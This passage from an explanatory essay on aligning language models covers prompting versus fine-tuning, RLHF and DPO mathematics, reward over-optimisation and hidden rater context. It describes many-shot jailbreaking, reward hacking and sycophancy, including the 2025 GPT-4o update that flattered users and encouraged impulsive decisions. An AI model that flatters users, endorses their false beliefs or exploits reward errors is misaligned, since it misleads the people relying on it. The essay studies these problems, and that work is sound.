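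The ceiling itself is open to a different objection. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from up to 16 numerical examples. Transformers trained on up to about 64 rules selected among those rules, as the selection account predicts, and did badly on new ones. Once the number of training rules passed a threshold somewhere between 16,000 and 33,000, transformers came close to the best possible performance on new rules.

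Their behaviour was still Bayesian in the sense that it matched a calculation that starts from all possible rules, not only the ones in training. Perhaps a base model trained on the work of millions of writers has similarly learned that people vary continuously in how often they are kind. Ten kind examples could then push A past 0.40. Linear regression is very different from human character, but the result is a reason to think the ceiling comes from assuming exactly three speakers.

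### Three examples and a set of rules

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to turn base models into assistants using only a prompt. They were encouraged by a comparison of Llama-2-7b-chat with its base model. At each position in the chat model's answers, they checked how the base model ranked the token the chat model chose. That token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

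Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the LIMA paper's idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches style. The support is weaker than it may seem, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already written. Also, in a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that makes it a refusal.

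The URIAL prompt is 1,011 tokens long. It describes a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three examples with answers restyled to greet the user, restate the question, list the main points and end with a friendly summary. In one example, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money. The answer expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

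GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and ChatGPT graded 200 answers to harmful prompts for safety. The average scores out of five were:

| Base model | Prompt template only | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

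Examples in a plain style helped Llama-2-7b much less, giving a score of 3.18. Fetching the most similar examples for each question from a pool of 800,000 raised this only to 3.72. But answers were graded partly on how engaging they were, and Lin and colleagues had restyled their examples to be engaging, so the scoring partly favoured the style they chose. They don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, which they expect may still be needed for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

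Going from three examples to eight raised Llama-2-7b's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered its score for every other quality, so adding examples can evidently improve one quality while worsening others.

### How far prompting falls short of a tuned model

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on nine base models with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up. GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten. Five of the nine give the general picture:

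| Model | Opening question, URIAL | Opening question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on the opening question for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which were in Lin and colleagues' original study. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter base model's score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned version's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. URIAL's early success may therefore be partly due to weak tuning at the time. These results also compare a 1,000-token prompt with a company's entire training effort, so they don't show whether prompting makes worse use of the same data.

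URIAL's scores are partly due to the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and applied a repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions, against 7.00 with URIAL. The examples therefore added about 0.4 points, while URIAL's written rules made no clear difference. Fine-tuned models scored about the same whatever the settings, so fine-tuning seems to make good answers likely enough that the choice of settings matters little.

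Zhao and colleagues then scrambled the examples. These are the opening-question scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Contents of the prompt | URIAL's 3 examples | 6 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Answers moved to the wrong question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Answers to other questions of the same type | 6.26 | 5.49 |
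| Answers to questions of a different type | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.95 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone did nearly as well as correct question-answer pairs, which suggests that the model learned little beyond what a good answer looks like. With six, correct pairing mattered more, and shuffling the answers among the questions made performance far worse. The Bayesian account can explain this, since six mismatched pairs give much stronger evidence that the writer ignores the question than three do. By contrast, Min and colleagues had found in earlier work on classification that random labels did little harm.

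Zhao and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations would help by adding examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality demonstrations written by GPT-4-Turbo. Scores on MT-Bench's opening questions rose as they went from 3 to 10 to 20 examples, then levelled off by about 30. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse beyond 100. Choosing examples carefully was more effective. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more rounds of searching raised it to 7.81. However, they had used MT-Bench's own questions to choose the examples. On a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, the best fourth example raised Llama's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

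### The same examples in the prompt and in the weights

The fairest test of fine-tuning against in-context demonstrations gives both the same data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B on 3 to 4,000 SkillMix demonstrations. They also put the same numbers of demonstrations in the prompt, up to the most that would fit, about 50 for Mistral and 250 for Llama.

On opening questions, Mistral did equally well with prompting and fine-tuning up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving beyond that. Llama did better with prompting between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompting score. A developer with only twenty good demonstrations would do at least as well putting them in the prompt as fine-tuning on them.

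The result reversed on follow-up questions. Although every SkillMix demonstration is a single question and answer, fine-tuning on them improved the answers to follow-ups, nearly to the level of the official tuned model in Mistral's case. Putting them in the prompt made those answers worse, eventually worse than with no examples. Zhao and colleagues think the model copies the single-exchange pattern of the prompt, where each new question is unrelated to the one before.

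If that is the cause, examples with follow-ups should help, and they do to some extent. Llama's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44 when each of URIAL's three examples was extended to two exchanges, and to 6.71 when three more two-exchange examples were added under a separate label. The tuned model scored 7.73. Mistral's score rose from 5.55 to 6.31 at best. Going from three extra examples to six helped neither model.

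Prompting sometimes generalises as well as fine-tuning, or better. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that prompting could generalise more flexibly, with exceptions (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*). In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used artificial languages with exact grammars, fine-tuning did better on strings like those in the examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings unlike them. These experiments test whether a model can extend information and grammatical rules, whereas a follow-up question tests whether it can tell which features of the examples the developer meant it to copy.

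### What has to be true for prompting to work

Demonstrations in the prompt work only if the behaviour is already latent in the model, and how often that holds is disputed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how accessible a behaviour is by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform well. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, a few kilobytes could be enough to adapt a pre-trained model. URIAL's 671 words are about four kilobytes. The paper also reports that many abilities take megabytes or gigabytes to reach after pre-training alone, and less than a kilobyte after post-training. The pre-trained model has these abilities, but no prompt of practical length would bring them out.

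*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the shallow part of what alignment adds from the rest. The shallow part was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but fell short on school mathematics and truthfulness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because training base models on mathematics problems can teach them long chains of reasoning that raise their scores on many other tests. Prompting therefore looks like a better way to specify manner than competence, and some tasks, such as giving kind and candid feedback on a business plan, need both.

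Earlier training also affects how well a model uses examples. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B sorted banking queries with close to chance accuracy when given one to five examples. It improved somewhat with 50 to 70 examples per category but stayed well behind the instruction-tuned version.

The examples must also resemble the wanted answers in every way the model might copy. *MedUPS* (2026) gave models five solved cases of uncommon diseases, with the diagnosis but not the reasoning, and accuracy fell for every open model and for both leading commercial models tested. The examples probably caused this by unintentionally encouraging short answers with too little reasoning, since the models that normally reasoned most lost the most accuracy. Examples that included the reasoning might have helped, so the result is a lower bound on what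 prompting can do.

Finally, the examples must fit in the context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Fifty SkillMix demonstrations, at about 640 tokens each, filled Mistral's 32,000-token context. At that length, the demonstrations Ouyang and colleagues collected for about 13,000 prompts would take over 8 million tokens. A fixed prompt needn't be slow, because the software can process it once and store the result. A developer can also train the model to behave as though the prompt were there, and then drop it.

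Demonstrations in the prompt let the developer change the specification for each request. The same model can answer an accountant curtly and a child gently, and the developer can undo the effect of a bad example by removing it. With fine-tuning, each change would need another training run.

### When the examples are bad

Anyone else who can write to the prompt can also change the specification. An attack called many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. Three of the personas that Bigelow and colleagues used came from work on this attack, and 128 examples were enough to make a model adopt them even though its developer had trained it to behave well. That training had made the personas unlikely but had not removed them. The S-curve makes testing harder, because 20 bad examples may have almost no effect even when 60 change the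 answers completely.

The three-speaker model also predicts that misbehaviour will spread between subjects. Only the troll writes insults, so a single insulting reply about a poem shifts all the weight to the troll and raises the probability of an insult about the business plan from 0.20 to 0.80. This would resemble emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad answer affects unrelated answers, but with prompting instead of fine-tuning. Bigelow and colleagues' results don't establish that this happens, because their test questions came from the same persona's questionnaire as their examples.

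Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give a reason to expect prompting and fine-tuning to differ here. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then scored the answers to 822 varied prompts. The more a prompt differed from the training data, as measured inside the base model, the less evil the answer was, with an average correlation of −0.73. They found no such trend when they used prompts to bring out a persona instead. If demonstrations act like those prompts, bad examples about poems would damage answers about business plans as much as answers about other poems.

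## What does RLHF assume about human comparisons?

RLHF turns people's comparisons into one score per answer, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The raters usually compare answers sampled from a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning. Their judgements reach the language model only as scores, so anything that one number per answer can't record is lost.

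### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))].

One justification, from Zeng and colleagues, is that a rater perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks the answer whose reward seems higher. The formula holds exactly if the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

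Suppose the raters of our business-plan feedback choose as though A has a reward of 2, B and C have 1 each, and D has −2. These raters like flattery as much as curt candour, so they split their comparisons of B and C evenly. They prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons and A to D in 98%.

The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, its loss is −ln P(winner beats loser). If raters choose A over B 73 times in 100, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(73/27), or about 0.99.

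The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 100 to all four rewards wouldn't change any prediction, so no particular score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

The formula also estimates the size of a difference from how often raters disagree. If every rater preferred A to B, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, whether they found A slightly better or vastly better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a reward model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still be far from people's true preferences.

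### Training against the scores

The simplest training algorithm, REINFORCE, has the model write an answer and then fine-tunes it on that answer as in supervised fine-tuning, but with the update multiplied by the answer's reward, which can be negative.

Newer versions first subtract a baseline from each reward. In RLOO, an answer's baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers to the business plan, one B, two Cs and one D. For B and for each C, the other answers average 0, so these three get a weight of +1 each. For D, the others average 1, so D gets −3. The update mostly discourages insults. A, which the raters like best, had only a 34% chance of appearing among the four, and it gets no direct encouragement if it doesn't appear.

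PPO is a more elaborate algorithm. It limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it uses an extra model to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. GRPO drops the extra model and, much like RLOO, compares each answer with the average and spread of a group.

### The best distribution for a given reward

All of these algorithms pursue roughly the same goal. If P is the starting model's distribution over answers and Q is the trained model's, they try to maximise

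Σ Q(a) r(a) − β D(Q ‖ P),

where D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. We can find the best Q exactly. Write Z for Σ P(a) exp(r(a)/β), and let

Q*(a) = P(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(Q*(a)/P(a)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in P cancel and leave

β ln Z − β D(Q ‖ Q*).

The first term doesn't depend on Q. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when Q equals Q*. So the ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

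| β | A, candid and kind | B, candid and curt | C, flattering | D, insulting | Average reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 0.66 |

At β = 2, training makes flattery more common than in the base model, even though the raters prefer A, because most of the probability that insults lose goes to answers that were already common. A dominates only at lower values of β. B and C stay in the ratio 3 to 4 throughout because they have the same reward.

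The starting model matters as much as the reward. If the starting model wrote A once in a thousand answers instead of once in ten, A's probability would reach only about 0.01 at β = 0.5. This is a good reason to fine-tune on demonstrations first. If we started from the fine-tuned model that gave A 0.80 and B 0.20, A's probability would rise to 0.92 at β = 1. The formula leaves some probability on every answer the starting model can write, unless that answer's reward is minus infinity, the limiting case that corresponds to a safe set.

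Real training doesn't reach this optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for two small models, one that summarised Reddit posts and one that responded to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. PPO and GRPO fell well short of this limit at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. It came close to the limit throughout, but it takes a lot of compute because it generates N answers to every question from a user.

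The penalty also stabilises training. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably with a KL penalty. The models drifted when trained instead with a bonus for varied output, which does not depend on the starting model, and the 2.8-billion-parameter one deteriorated badly. The KL penalty grows as a model moves away from the starting model and so pulls it back, which the bonus does not do.

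### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. The rearranged version above expresses an answer's reward through how much more likely the trained model makes it. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards:

r(a) − r(b) = β ln(Q*(a)/P(a)) − β ln(Q*(b)/P(b)).

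At β = 1, for instance, A becomes 2.77 times as likely as before and B 1.02 times. The logarithms of those two numbers differ by 1, as do the rewards of A and B.

The developer can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the comparisons directly. For a comparison that w wins and l loses, the loss is

−ln σ( β ln(Q(w)/P(w)) − β ln(Q(l)/P(l)) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

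DPO is simpler than PPO and uses less memory because it needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. But its loss depends only on the answers that appear in the comparisons. Suppose the data contain only comparisons in which answer A beat answer B. The loss then approaches its minimum as B's probability approaches zero, regardless of how probable other answers are. A model that wrote A 5% of the time and insults the other 95% would therefore fit these comparisons perfectly.

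Zeng and colleagues describe a similar example in which DPO can put probability on an answer to which the starting model gives none. The RLHF optimum can't, because it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer. They also cite a test on a public dataset of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. PPO's lead is modest and comes from a single judge, but it agrees with the theory that DPO's results worsen more than PPO's when the comparisons cover few of the possible answers.

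### Answers that nobody compared

An explicit reward model has its own coverage problem. Raters compare answers the language model currently writes, but training then shifts it towards answers it rarely wrote before, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

Suppose that once in every ten thousand attempts the base model writes a fifth answer, E, which consists of impressive headings with nothing useful under them. Raters would give it −2, but no rater has seen one, and the reward model gives it 5. Using the same formula as before:

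| β | Share of E | Average according to the reward model | Average according to the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 4.98 | −1.97 |

The reward model's average keeps rising, while the raters' average rises and then falls sharply. The error in E's reward is inside the exponential, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the harm from reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

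Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised against those. As the KL divergence grew, the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell. Later work found the same rise and fall with DPO. According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, over-optimisation can begin before DPO has completed one pass through its data.

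Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). In their model, the highest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The developer should therefore let K grow with ln M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

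In an experiment to test this, a 70-billion-parameter gold model judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on its choices, then used for best-of-N on new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The best gold reward followed the predicted curve closely (R² between 0.97 and 0.99 without noise in the choices). For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse.

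Comparisons have steeply diminishing returns on either curve. Under the square-root formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a language model against their reward models or use human raters, so their result is better evidence of the curve's shape than of how many comparisons a real project needs.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. Retraining on the model's latest answers worked for PARED's classifier. The survey reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback also slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

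Another remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this brings the result closer to the ideal, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Their proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If every model overrates flattery because all the raters did, averaging won't correct this.

### Is judging easier than writing?

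Comparisons are useful in practice because many people can recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. A contractor who can't write feedback that is both candid and kind, for example, may still prefer such feedback when shown it. Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations usually cost more to collect than comparisons, and that reinforcement learning lets the model find answers better than any in the demonstrations.

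Comparing two answers is easier than writing one only if the rater can tell which is better. Suppose one answer warns that the rent in a business plan exceeds the projected sales, and the other is warm and encouraging. A rater who doesn't check the figures may notice only the difference in tone. Writing a demonstration would at least have forced the rater to engage with the plan.

Random mistakes do surprisingly little damage. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the gold model's choices, and the best achievable reward still followed much the same curve, though less tightly. Mistakes that raters share do more harm, because the reward model learns them as preferences and more comparisons reinforce them.

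### One score for everybody

In our example, B and C split their comparisons evenly. Every rater may be indifferent between the two, or half the raters may value candour and can't stand flattery, while the other half feel the opposite. The comparisons and the rewards look identical in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had and what mood they were in.

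"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when comparisons depend on information the reward model doesn't see, such as who made them, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer drawn at random. It ignores how much is at stake for each person. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

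The same could happen with the business plan. Suppose 80% of users are casually considering an idea and slightly prefer flattery to curt candour, while 20% are about to invest their savings. Suppose also that flattery is worth 1 point to each user in the first group, candour is worth 10 points to each user in the second, and the alternative is worth nothing to either group. Candour is then worth an average of 2 points per user and flattery 0.8, but flattery wins 80% of the comparisons.

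Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only comparisons, however many, can always recover the ranking by average benefit. They also show that Bradley–Terry does recover it if, roughly, the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That condition seems reasonable for tired or careless raters, but not for raters with different needs.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win and regards B as its main rival can help A by voting for D over B, even if they prefer B to D.

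Sometimes a single score per answer can't even match the majority's preferences. Suppose three raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. Zeng and colleagues use an example with the same structure to motivate a method that learns preference probabilities directly and looks for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time against any other model's. On a summarisation task, the resulting model won 59.8% of comparisons with one trained by ordinary RLHF.

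The clearest experimental evidence of harm comes from a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers:

| Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
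|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model had no information about which standard applied to which comparison, and on a quarter of the jailbreaks helpfulness outweighed harm in its scores. Another kind of reward model was trained to predict a range of scores for each answer, and answers were judged by the bottom of the range. One version preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time and agreed with raters about helpfulness 66.2% of the time. This method marks down answers that score well by one standard and terribly by the other, because their range is wide. Nobody trained a chatbot on these reward models to see whether the improvement would carry over.

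For a product with a very large audience, there may be no single right answer to learn. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

### Raters who like to hear that they are right

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study one form of it, in which the model endorses a user's false belief, and trace it from the raters' choices to the trained model's behaviour.

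They derive the effect of training from the formula for the optimum. A behaviour becomes more common when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher over the answers that show it than over the answers that don't. In our example at β = 1, that average is 2.72 for flattery and 2.64 for everything else, so flattery increases slightly, from 0.400 to 0.407. With a strong penalty, the comparison reduces to the average rewards, which are 1 for flattery and 0.17 for the rest. The average for the rest is low because they include the insults. A little training can therefore increase flattery even when the raters' favourite answer isn't flattering.

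Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake higher than correcting it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it came from.

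The answers in the scoring test may differ from what the model would write unprompted, because it was told either to agree with the user or to correct them. Still, the reward models sometimes gave higher scores to answers that agreed with a user's false belief, and the raters behind them presumably had the same preference. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, sycophancy should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A business owner rating feedback on their own plan, for example, is unlikely to be impartial.

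They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to keep sycophancy at its original level. In our example, the penalty would be 0.33 at β = 2, 0.03 at β = 1, and zero at β = 0.5. But it is only meant to prevent an increase, and our base model already flatters 40% of the time. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the developer would have to build separately from the comparisons, and the language model might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

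### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

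The thumbs-up data fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture well, because the person rating the answer also asked the question. The rating also comes straight after the answer, so someone about to put their savings into a bad plan may well click thumbs-up on C and find out only a year later that it was poor advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's first post about the incident, the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

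The checks before release had much the same weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

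This is a company's account of its own mistake rather than an experiment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI noted, for instance, that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. But if the account is broadly right, the training correctly followed feedback that specified the wrong behaviour.

### Feedback from written rules

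A developer who doesn't trust raters' preferences can write down rules and have a language model apply them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then did supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used a principle to choose the better answer from each pair. The researchers trained a reward model in the usual way, using these choices for harmlessness and human comparisons for helpfulness.

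For the business plan, the rule might be "Point out serious problems, and don't praise work that doesn't deserve it". If an AI grader using this rule prefers B to C in 95% of comparisons instead of 50%, the reward for C falls from 1 to −1.94. If the other rewards stay the same, the optimum at β = 1 is A 0.45, B 0.50, C 0.03 and D 0.02. This one-sentence rule would reduce the probability of C, the flattering response, to 0.03, from the 0.41 that resulted from a great many human comparisons.

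Shapira and colleagues think their results support this sort of feedback, because they attribute sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a fault in how reward models learn those preferences. Another advantage of the rule is that anyone can read it and object to it, whereas it is much harder to read 33,000 comparisons and notice that they favour flattery.

The rest of the pipeline still has the same problems, though. The reward model must extrapolate to answers unlike those the grader compared, and the language model can exploit its mistakes. The grader also has to apply the rule as its author meant it. What counts as undeserved praise depends on how good the plan is, so a grader that overlooks the rent will misjudge A and C just as a careless contractor would. Graders are usually language models trained on earlier demonstrations and human comparisons, so they may have picked up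 the raters' preference for agreement too. A single grader also tends to repeat the same mistakes, whereas a thousand contractors make somewhat different ones.

### How developers combine the methods

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it starts from a base model, fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by people or by existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. These rewards reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Demonstrations, human feedback and written rules therefore all contribute to the same model. *The Assistant Axis*, from 2026, describes a similar mixture.

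For tasks with checkable answers, developers can train models without human raters or AI graders. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1 partly with rewards from programs that ran code against test cases or checked the answers to mathematics problems. Zeng and colleagues describe one reproduction of this work, in which an answer earned 1 point for the right format and lost 1 for the wrong format. A correct solution earned another 2 points, and an unreadable or missing one lost 2.

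A reward based on automatic checks specifies very little beyond correctness. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on such rewards, wrote poorly and mixed languages within an answer. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used automatic checks early in training, then demonstrations and preferences in later stages to improve the writing.

No program can check whether feedback on a business plan is candid and kind, so the developer has to rely on people to judge it, directly or through a grader. Someone also has to decide how much each reward counts, which can't be worked out from the comparisons because raters only chose between answers. OpenAI says the choice of rewards and their relative weights shapes the model's final behaviour, and calls finding the right set "a difficult question".

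## What happens when the methods are tested against each other?

Anthropic in 2021 and OpenAI in 2022 each compared several of these methods, using models that are weak by today's standards. Neither company gave the methods equal data or human effort, and later comparisons have had similar problems.

### Prompting, copying and ranking at seven model sizes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used seven Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To test prompting, two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before each question. The team wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer the model favoured.

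The prompt improved the models' choices, and the benefit grew with model size. Choices on questions about harm also improved, even though the assistant refused no harmful requests in the prompt's 14 conversations. This fits the idea that examples in a prompt lead a model to imitate a kind of speaker, including habits the examples don't show. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python but made the two largest better.

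Askell and colleagues compared three kinds of training on nine datasets. Imitation learning is SFT on good answers. Binary discrimination trains a model to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, such as code that passes its tests from code that fails. Ranked preference modelling trains a model to score answers of many levels of quality, such as summaries. On the three ranked datasets, the preference models picked the better answer much more often than the imitation models did. On the six binary datasets, the discrimination models and the imitation models differed little.

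The binary and ranked data were used with the same pairwise loss, so the contrast comes from the data rather than the algorithm. The business plan example suggests why. Ranking the four answers from A to D gives six comparisons. Copying A conveys at most three of them, that A beats B, C and D, and loses the order of B, C and D. If the only labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", copying the acceptable answers loses much less. Miyaoka and Inoue's classifier makes this kind of binary distinction, so it may add less to a good set of demonstrations than a ranking would.

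The comparison still gave the preference models an advantage, because they saw bad answers as well as good ones. It also measured only how well a model chose between answers. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with the preference models, but they didn't test that in this experiment. They also didn't compare prompting with preference modelling on the same data.

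### What human judges preferred in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues asked people to compare whole answers. They took prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data and set the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with RLHF, against other versions of GPT-3:

| InstructGPT's opponent | Judges preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with no examples | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
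| GPT-3 after SFT on contractors' demonstrations | 73% |
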